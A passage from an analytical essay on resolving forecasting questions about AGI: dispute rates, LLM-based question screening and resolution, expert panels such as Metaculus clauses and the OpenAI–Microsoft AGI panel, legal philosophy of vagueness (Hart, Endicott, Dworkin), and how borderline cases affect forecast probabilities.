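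People who propose outcomes to UMA are right more often than the models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports accuracy of 98.2 per cent for proposers and 89.3 per cent for GPT-4o on Polymarket questions. The proposers' error rate of 1.8 per cent is close to the 1.5 per cent of proposals that people dispute. The two rates come from different samples, but it would make sense for them to be close if most disputes corrected a proposal that was simply wrong.

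In all these comparisons, "right" means matching the official outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that large holders of UMA tokens can influence rulings, so a model could disagree with a ruling because the ruling was bad. Wen and colleagues don't analyze the 27 markets on which DeepSeek and the official outcome differed. Those markets would be the most useful for studying vagueness, since they could show whether the model had missed a fact or read the rules differently.

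Models and voters may also agree because they default to the same answer when the rules are unclear. Suppose the rules don't settle 40 of the 259 markets, and voters answer No to all of them because No feels safer. A model that also defaults to No would match all 40. A model that guessed would match about 20, and its overall agreement would be about eight percentage points lower. The first model would score higher only because it shares the voters' preference for No, which the criteria did not require.

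### Screening questions with language models

Language models can also look for ambiguity before a question opens. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes questions, checks them and resolves them several months later. It starts from news articles and company forecasts, uses web research to suggest questions, and adds definitions and a source for each one.

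The instructions for this step recommend replacing a vague event with a sign of it that is easier to define. For example, a question on whether China and Taiwan will go to war could instead ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" would still need a definition, but it is much easier to define than "war".

A separate model then screens each question for ambiguity. It checks whether the question defines its key terms, gives a time zone and year for every date and uses exact numerical thresholds, and whether it could resolve against its spirit on a technicality. It also estimates, from 0 to 100, how clear the source will be, which the instructions explain as whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome. This is a weaker requirement than Howard's clairvoyance test, in which the wording must fix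 the answer, because readers could also agree through a shared habit of interpretation.

A question had to receive the top rating of "great" for both clarity and overall quality, and a third check had to find that a model could very certainly resolve it. Only 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates, so the system discarded 89 per cent. The share that failed for ambiguity alone must be smaller, because a question could also fail for being trivial or lacking an accessible source.

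Outside forecasters who read 149 of the system's questions judged 8 per cent to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Fewer seem to have failed in practice, since an expert who carefully resolved a random 100 found that three needed annulment. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the named source didn't publish the required figures for the other two. None needed annulment because of a borderline case, though with a sample of this size the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. This is consistent with the point that criteria only have to deal with what actually happens, so a question with a visible flaw often resolves without difficulty.

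Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9 per cent of their questions need annulment, compared with about 8 per cent on Metaculus, and conclude that their system does better than human authors. The confidence interval for their estimate, 1.1 to 8.4 per cent, includes the Metaculus rate. Their questions also resolved within about three months, while Metaculus questions can stay open for years, which leaves more time for sources to disappear and unforeseen cases to arise.

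Bosse and colleagues resolved the questions with three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, adding Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for the 131 questions on which the copies disagreed. When checked against the expert's answers, the system made four errors in 100 questions. It gave the wrong answer to two and answered two that it should have annulled. Dai and colleagues report similar accuracy for a model that resolved the questions in their benchmark. It was correct on 96.9 per cent of a sample that people checked by hand.

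Bosse and colleagues' system was much worse at recognizing that a question had no usable answer. It annulled only one of the three questions in the sample that should have been annulled. In the full set of 1,499, it annulled five, all because of Opus. The Gemini models alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini's tendency to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allow the source. The instructions may have contributed too, because they start with a request for a Yes or No and require the model to read the criteria extremely literally. Kota's models also had to choose between Yes and No. A model that must choose will answer even in a perfect borderline case, so its answer is no evidence that the case was clear.

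Dai and colleagues had to guard against the opposite problem, because in their benchmark the models write questions and earn points if the answers would be informative. If the average had excluded questions that nobody could resolve, a model could have protected its score by writing vague ones, so Dai and colleagues gave unresolvable questions zero points.

### How little of this evidence concerns AI

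None of these studies gives a dispute rate for questions about AI. Mahrous and Di Pietro group their markets into cryptocurrency and finance, sports, esports, weather, politics and media, and "other events", which make up 8 per cent of the total. Markets on AI could be in several of these groups. Bosse and colleagues use twelve topics, ranging from hurricanes to Iran's nuclear program, but have no category for AI. They note that starting from news articles favors current affairs over science and technology.

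Kota's 1,189 questions include ten on science and technology. The best method matched Kalshi's ruling on six of them, and the three models disagreed with one another on four. Ten questions are too few to show that the subject is harder than others, as Kota warns.

Even a complete list of AI markets might reveal little about how often they are disputed. If their true dispute rate were 0.31 per cent, a set of 100 would have about a 27 per cent chance of containing any dispute. At three times that rate, the chance would be about 61 per cent, so finding one dispute, or none, would hardly distinguish between the two rates. The Metaculus annulment rate of about 8 per cent may be a better guide to long-running questions such as 5121 and 11861, but it covers every subject on the site and doesn't separate annulments for vague wording from those for missing data.

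## Whether resolution panels find the answer or make it

When the criteria leave a case open, someone still has to record an outcome, even if that outcome is an annulment. Platforms differ in who does this and what rules they follow. Under some rules the resolver can get the answer wrong, while under others her opinion determines the answer.

### Who decides

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the original version of question 3479, provides for a majority vote "in case of contention" over whether a system qualifies. The voters are the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith. The March 2023 copy at Our World in Data has the same clause.

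The question's author has more power on a three-person panel than his one vote suggests. Suppose he thinks a borderline system qualifies, while 70 per cent of AI experts think it doesn't. If he invites two experts at random, the panel will rule Yes if at least one of them agrees with him, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. A panel of three random experts would rule Yes only about 22 per cent of the time.

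The arrangement may also have to last until January 2200, because Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) can stay open that long, but the clause provides no successor for the author.

Metaculus now advises against such clauses. Under its guidelines, only the site's administrators resolve questions, and question writers should not give that job to authors or other members. An administrator resolving question 3479 would therefore have to treat the vote as a fact that the criteria refer to, like a published score, and enter the result.

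Metaculus uses a Resolution Council to make ambiguous resolutions less likely on a few important questions, roughly those that might rank in the top 1 per cent for impact. The council is a person or group, identified in the criteria, who picks the resolution that "best aligns" with the question and its criteria. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement.

A council can also resolve questions that no published source could settle. For example, it might be asked for its best estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run so far, a figure developers often keep secret. Or it might be asked whether the methods available in 2027 could have produced a program that beats everyone at some board game, if anyone had tried to build one. The Forecasting Research Institute goes further and makes the panel's opinion the event to be forecast, asking forecasters whether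 most members of an expert panel will agree that AGI exists.

Under Manifold's guidance, moderators should correct a market author's ruling if it is a blatant mistake, meaning that everyone agrees it is wrong under the criteria. If there is room for interpretation and the ruling can be defended, "even if poorly", moderators may comment on it but must not change it.

On Polymarket, a disputed outcome can go to a vote of UMA's token holders, in which larger stakes carry more weight. Wen and colleagues warn that a small group could decide the outcome if tokens are concentrated or few holders take part. The system uses financial incentives to keep voters honest, but it has no independent record of the right answer, so any reward for a correct vote has to depend on how other people voted. A holder who thinks Zelensky wore a suit, but expects most others to vote No, then has a reason to vote No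 as well.

### The panel in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

For six months, an expert panel on AGI also had a role in a very large commercial contract. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, had certain rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Willison points out that a contract needs something more concrete. According to a 2024 press report that he quotes, the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition included a number, but somebody would still have had to judge whether a system was able to earn that much before it had done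 so.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The panel could not raise the matter itself, so it would have nothing to decide unless OpenAI declared AGI.

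OpenAI and Microsoft appear to have dropped the panel before it ruled on anything. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the announcement doesn't mention a panel. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer an independent panel to declare that AGI has arrived.

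The parties thus went from a vague term to a profit figure, then to a panel, and finally to a calendar date. A date requires no judgment, but it has nothing to do with AGI. Companies that want to know when payments stop can accept this, but a forecasting platform can't because its users want to know about AGI.

### Three accounts of a ruling

Suppose a question requires a system to pass a test "reliably", and the best system passes 80 times in 100. Assume that this is a borderline case and that a panel votes Yes.

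On one account of this vote, the criteria did not settle whether 80 passes were enough, and the panel's vote made "reliably" more precise. On a second account, the criteria and the facts had already settled that the system was reliable, and the panel discovered this. On a third, the vote determined who gets the points or the money but did not affect what "reliably" means.

These accounts give different answers to some practical questions.

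| | The panel finds the answer | The panel makes the answer | The panel only ends the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be wrong about a borderline case? | Yes | No, though it can choose badly | No |
| Must it respect clear cases? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should it treat similar cases alike? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

A resolution panel finds the answer when a question is hard to resolve because information is missing. For example, if the developer kept the transcripts private and the panel gets to read them, it can discover that three of the 80 passes were recording errors.

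The view that panels find the answer is harder to defend for a true borderline case. Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that even vague words have exact boundaries, but that nobody can know where they are. If they are right, a system with 80 passes either is reliable or isn't, but the panel could vote correctly only by luck. If there is no exact boundary, the word's meaning gives the panel no answer to find. The panel could still find one if something other than the meaning of "reliably" settles the case, a possibility legal philosophers have argued about at length.

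### Final rulings and correct rulings

A panel may be finding the answer rather than making it, even when nobody can overrule the panel. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *The Concept of Law* (1961), replying to people who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

Hart considered a game whose players at first keep the score themselves and later appoint an official scorer, whose rulings are final but not infallible. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. He can get it wrong, and the players can see that he has, but the ruling stands because the game has to go on. Hart contrasted this with a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. Here the scorer can't make a mistake, because there is no other standard to judge him by. Hart allowed that people might enjoy such a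 game if the scorer used his discretion with some regularity.

Metaculus doesn't treat a ruling as correct just because an administrator issued it. It admits that some resolutions were errors, given the information available at the time, and it may re-resolve those questions. Someone who first complains about unclear criteria after a question has closed needs stronger evidence than someone who raised the problem while it was open.

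Manifold's guidance for moderators makes a similar distinction. A ruling stands if it is within the range of defensible readings, but not if it is obviously wrong. The author must therefore get the clear cases right but has discretion over the rest, which is close to what the precisifier thesis predicts.

A question about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists is much closer to scorer's discretion. Even if the panelists are wrong about AGI, "yes" is the correct answer when most of them agree that it exists, because the question is about their agreement.

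Some questions are hard to classify. The creator of the Manifold market on "weak AGI" wrote that he would resolve it Yes if he believed that a system qualified and most industry experts agreed (the exchange is on Manifold, below the market). One trader took this to mean he was relying on expert consensus instead of Metaculus' strict criteria. Another asked what would happen if the experts called a system weak AGI even though it definitely hadn't solved *Montezuma's Revenge*. Such a system would clearly fail the criteria of Metaculus question 3479, so a Yes could not count as making those criteria more precise.

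The same problem could arise within question 3479. Its panel is supposed to decide whether a system "satisfies the resolution criteria". If all three members voted Yes for a system that passed its Turing test 10 times in 100, they would have replaced "reliably" with a weaker standard. The administrator would then have to choose between two parts of the question's text, one requiring reliability and the other giving the decision to a majority. Metaculus' policy of following the written text wouldn't settle which part she should follow.

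Whether a case is clear also depends on whether one looks at the criteria or at the word they replaced. North Korea had clearly launched a missile in the ordinary sense of "launch", but the answer under the question's confirmation rule was clearly No. A participant in *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* sees some merit in a willingness to step back from technicalities. A resolver who had done so for the missile question would have given the answer that most readers thought obvious. But she would have overruled the criteria, which is a different power from filling a gap in them, and penalized forecasters who had relied on the confirmation rule.

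### Judges and vague laws

Judges had to deal with vague wording long before forecasting platforms did. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott discusses an English statute against outdoor raves whose music is likely to cause "serious distress" to people living nearby. He imagines a million rave organizers in court, one after another. The first played music at a deafening volume, each of the others played it imperceptibly more quietly than the one before, and the last could hardly be heard. The court should convict the first and acquit the last. If it gives each organizer a verdict, it must at some point convict one and acquit the next, although nobody could hear any difference between their raves.

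Endicott concludes that the law sometimes gives no answer and that judges have a duty to decide anyway. This supports the precisifier thesis, or at least the claim that judges aren't reporting an existing answer in some of their rulings. For example, a court that convicts organizer 500,000 and acquits organizer 500,001 hasn't discovered that distress begins between them.

But the comparison is limited because a judge usually has to decide a case, whereas a Metaculus administrator can annul a question. Judges sometimes have to make an answer because they have no alternative, while an administrator who rules Yes on a question she could have annulled has chosen to make one.

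Ronald Dworkin, the best-known opponent of this view of judges, argued that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer. In an essay reprinted in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), he considers a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and a contract that two people signed on a Sunday. Even if it is vague whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, Dworkin argued, the law need not be indeterminate, because a statute's effect on the law doesn't depend only on what its words mean. Judges should also ask which reading fits best with the principles and policies that justify the statute, and that question may have an answer even if the meaning of the words doesn't settle the case.

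Metaculus administrators sometimes use common sense to settle what a question's text leaves open. For a question about whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030, they don't count the bombs of 1945, even if the text fails to exclude them, because counting them would make the question pointless. It is fair to call this finding the answer, since any sensible forecaster would have read the question the same way.

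The method failed on a question about whether Facebook would implement a feature before 2026 to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook already had such a feature when the question opened, but the question's author didn't know. An administrator could have argued that the author wanted to know whether the feature would exist, so the answer was Yes. She could equally have argued that he wanted to know about a future event, so only a new feature would count. The question resolved as Ambiguous.

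Questions about AGI are more like the Facebook question. Question 5121 is presumably meant to show when AI becomes generally intelligent, but that purpose is vaguer than the question's criteria. Two experts who share the purpose could disagree about whether a robot built its car autonomously if it needed one remark from an engineer. A platform also has other purposes, such as being fair to people who have already forecast, and these may favor a different reading.

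Dworkin's approach therefore reduces the number of borderline cases but doesn't eliminate them. When the wording leaves a case open, a resolver can sometimes find the answer by considering why anybody would ask the question. If the case is still open after that, she has to choose an answer.

Another of Dworkin's objections to judicial discretion is that a judge who makes new law to decide a case applies it to people who acted before it existed. Similarly, a panel that makes an answer scores forecasters against a rule that didn't exist when they forecast. Metaculus gives this kind of fairness as a reason for annulling questions. The objection gives forecasters grounds for complaint when panels make answers, but it doesn't show that panels never do so.

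### One case or a general line

A precisification normally covers every case, as "at least 80 of 100" does. A vote covers the case in front of the panel.

Suppose "reliably" is borderline for every number of passes from 60 to 89. A precisification can then set the threshold anywhere from 60 to 90, which gives 31 possibilities. If the panel accepts a system with 80 passes, it rules out the thresholds from 81 to 90. This makes the word more precise, but 21 possible thresholds remain, from 60 to 80.

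The panel members may not agree on a threshold either. Suppose one would accept 70 passes, another would require 78 and the third 85. The panel then accepts a system with 80 passes by two votes to one. On a single scale like this, a majority vote always gives the same result as the middle member's threshold, so the panel acts as if it had set the threshold at 78. But nobody has announced that threshold, and two of the three members would disagree with it. Outsiders learn only that it is 80 or lower.

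Panel votes can show where the line falls only if the members have settled thresholds, rather than judging each system without regard to earlier ones. Tossing a coin for each doubtful system would also end every dispute, but a quarter of the time it would accept a system with 80 passes and reject one with 81. A panel does more than end disputes only if its members would avoid such inconsistency.

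*Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "restaurant" and "regularly sell" required. Five years after making the bet, the parties brought in an arbiter to settle the dispute and operationalize the question further. This was precisification in the full sense, because the arbiter had to supply conditions that the bet lacked.

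Question 3479 asks when something will first happen, so its panel could meet more than once. If it rejected a system with 80 passes in 2027 and accepted one with 86 in 2028, anyone could infer a threshold between 81 and 86. But the clause doesn't require the author to choose the same two experts each time. A new pair could accept a system with 78 passes, even though an earlier pair had rejected one with 80.

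The clause also does not make a ruling binding on other questions, the way a higher court's ruling binds a lower court. Questions 3479 and 5121 both require a unified system. If the first panel decided that a chatbot joined to a separate robot controller was unified, the voters on question 5121 could still decide the opposite. Forecasters on question 5121 would be wise to take the first ruling into account, but only as evidence of how experts tend to think.

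In a borderline case, the panel makes an answer for one system under one question. It draws a general line only if it states a rule or its members keep deciding similar cases the same way. The thesis that a panel is a precisifier is therefore true only in a weaker form.

### When to call the panel

Question 3479 allows a vote only if there is "contention." A public argument between leading researchers counts, but one puzzled comment below the question probably doesn't. The word is harder to apply when a dozen forecasters object and everyone else thinks the answer is obvious. If the author declines to call a vote, the objectors may reply that their objection is contention.

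The procedure can change the result. Suppose the administrator, ruling alone, would decide No on a doubtful system, and a panel would decide Yes. The outcome then depends on whether a disagreement is big enough to count as contention, even though the system and the criteria for judging it are the same either way.

UMA has a much clearer trigger. A trader must post a bond within the time limit to dispute an outcome, so complaining in the comments doesn't count. This works because the trigger doesn't depend on whether the case is doubtful. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also had a clear trigger, which was OpenAI declaring AGI. Its weakness was that OpenAI had both the power to start the process and a financial stake in the result.

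A Resolution Council avoids the problem by ruling on its question even when no one disagrees. But this means experts have to spend time on easy cases as well as hard ones, which may be one reason Metaculus uses councils for so few questions.

### What a forecast then measures

If the resolver gets the clear cases right, the probability that a question resolves Yes has two parts:

P(Yes) = P(clear Yes) + P(borderline) × P(ruled Yes, given borderline).

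Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that some system will clearly meet the criteria, a 20 per cent chance that the best system will be a borderline case, and a 50 per cent chance that every system will clearly fail. She expects the panel to rule Yes on 60 per cent of borderline cases. Her forecast should be 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.42.

Occasional mistakes have little effect on the formula's result. If the resolver misjudges 2 per cent of the clear cases in each direction, the total rises from 42 to 42.4 per cent.

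Now suppose the panel annuls half of the borderline cases and decides the rest as before. The question then has a 10 per cent chance of being annulled and a 90 per cent chance of being scored. Clear successes contribute 30 percentage points to the chance of a scored Yes, and borderline cases that the panel rules Yes add 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6 points. Among scored outcomes, the chance of Yes is 0.36 / 0.90, or 40 per cent, so the forecaster should report 40 instead of 42.

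The forecast falls because the cases removed by annulment would have resolved Yes more often than the clear cases, of which 30 out of 80 (37.5 per cent) are successes. Annulling some borderline cases would make no difference if the panel ruled Yes on 37.5 per cent of them, and would raise the forecast if it ruled Yes less often.

Someone who uses the formula to work backwards from the forecast can recover little about the chance of a clear success. If the forecast is 42 per cent and she knows only that borderline cases have a probability of 20 per cent, that chance could be anything from 22 per cent, if the panel always rules Yes on them, to 42 per cent, if it always rules No.

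A reader can conclude even less from a forecast if she doesn't know the probability of a borderline case. One forecaster may give a clear success a 40 per cent chance and a borderline case a 10 per cent chance, and expect a strict panel that accepts one borderline case in five. The resulting forecast is 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 42 per cent. Another may give a clear success a 10 per cent chance and a borderline case a 40 per cent chance, and expect a generous panel that accepts four in five. That forecast is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.8, also 42 per cent. The site would show the same number for both forecasters, although they have very different expectations of AI.

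### Forecasting the panel instead of the event

Critics of panels complain that people end up forecasting the panel's decision rather than the event itself. The creator of Manifold's "weak AGI" market did so openly. He wrote that he basically expected weak AGI by the deadline but was betting No because he doubted that industry experts would recognize it.

A market on the 2026 conflict in Iran depended on whether American forces entered the country. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that the price of Yes fell almost to zero because traders generally agreed that the mission to rescue the crew of an F-15E didn't count. UMA's oracle then resolved the market Yes, which cost traders money. In terms of the formula, the borderline case had already happened, so the price was almost entirely a forecast of the ruling.

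Nechepurenko writes that a statistical test of traders' skill would class the people who bought No as "unskilled losers", although they had responded to public information about an ambiguous criterion. He knows of no method that separates doubt about the criteria from knowledge about the event, and he wonders whether the separation is meaningful.

Whether the ruling was unfair to those traders depends on which account of it is right, and the price history looks the same under both. If the criteria already covered a rescue mission, the traders misread the contract and deserved to lose, but if the oracle made the answer, they lost because they failed to predict its choice.

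The complaint is weaker for questions with good criteria. Every forecasting question has a resolver, so every forecast is partly a prediction of the resolver's ruling. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law as prophecies of what the courts will do. Hart objected that a judge can't see the law this way, because she can't decide a case by predicting her own decision. But Holmes's view fits a forecaster rather well, since her score depends on the ruling. As long as the resolver respects clear cases, predicting the ruling is the same as predicting the event except in borderline cases. If those have a probability of 2 per cent, the panel's handling of them can't change the forecast by more than two percentage points, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the panel.

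A panel therefore causes the most trouble when the question asks only for its opinion, and the least when it serves as a backup to detailed criteria. Whether experts will agree that AGI exists, for example, depends on what they mean by "AGI" at the time. If they raise their standards, the forecast date should be later even if nobody's view of the technology has changed. The panel's opinion also matters more as systems come close to meeting the criteria, which is when people are most likely to consult the forecast.

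Platforms could report the two parts of a forecast separately by asking forecasters for the probability of a borderline case as well as the probability of Yes. But to score the first probability, someone would have to decide whether the case had been borderline. A second question about the panel's vote would be easier to resolve. Forecasters who expect a unanimous ruling probably expect a clear case, and if they expect a split, their main forecast depends more on who is on the panel. A unanimous vote doesn't always mean the case was clear, because the panelists may share a bias.

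Another approach is to ask in a separate question whether the criteria captured the right thing. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves when Metaculus question 5121 does. Its creator will rule No if he feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, and Yes if calling it that seems absurd. The price in a copy of the market was 76 per cent, which suggests that traders expected question 5121 to resolve on a system that falls short of AGI. The market was tiny, so this is weak evidence. This approach separates the ruling on Metaculus' criteria from the judgement about general intelligence, but it adds another resolver with borderline cases of his own.

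If the creator is unsure, he may resolve the market to a percentage, probably the average answer from a few AI safety researchers, so that he doesn't have to force a borderline case into Yes or No. Suppose every borderline case in the earlier example resolved to 60 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance of a clear success and a 20 per cent chance of a borderline case, a Yes share that pays a dollar would still be worth 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.6, or 42 cents. But in a borderline case its holder would receive 60 cents for certain, instead of a 60 per cent chance of a dollar. The price would still depend on what the researchers thought, but a single researcher who changed her mind could no longer reduce the payout from a dollar to nothing.
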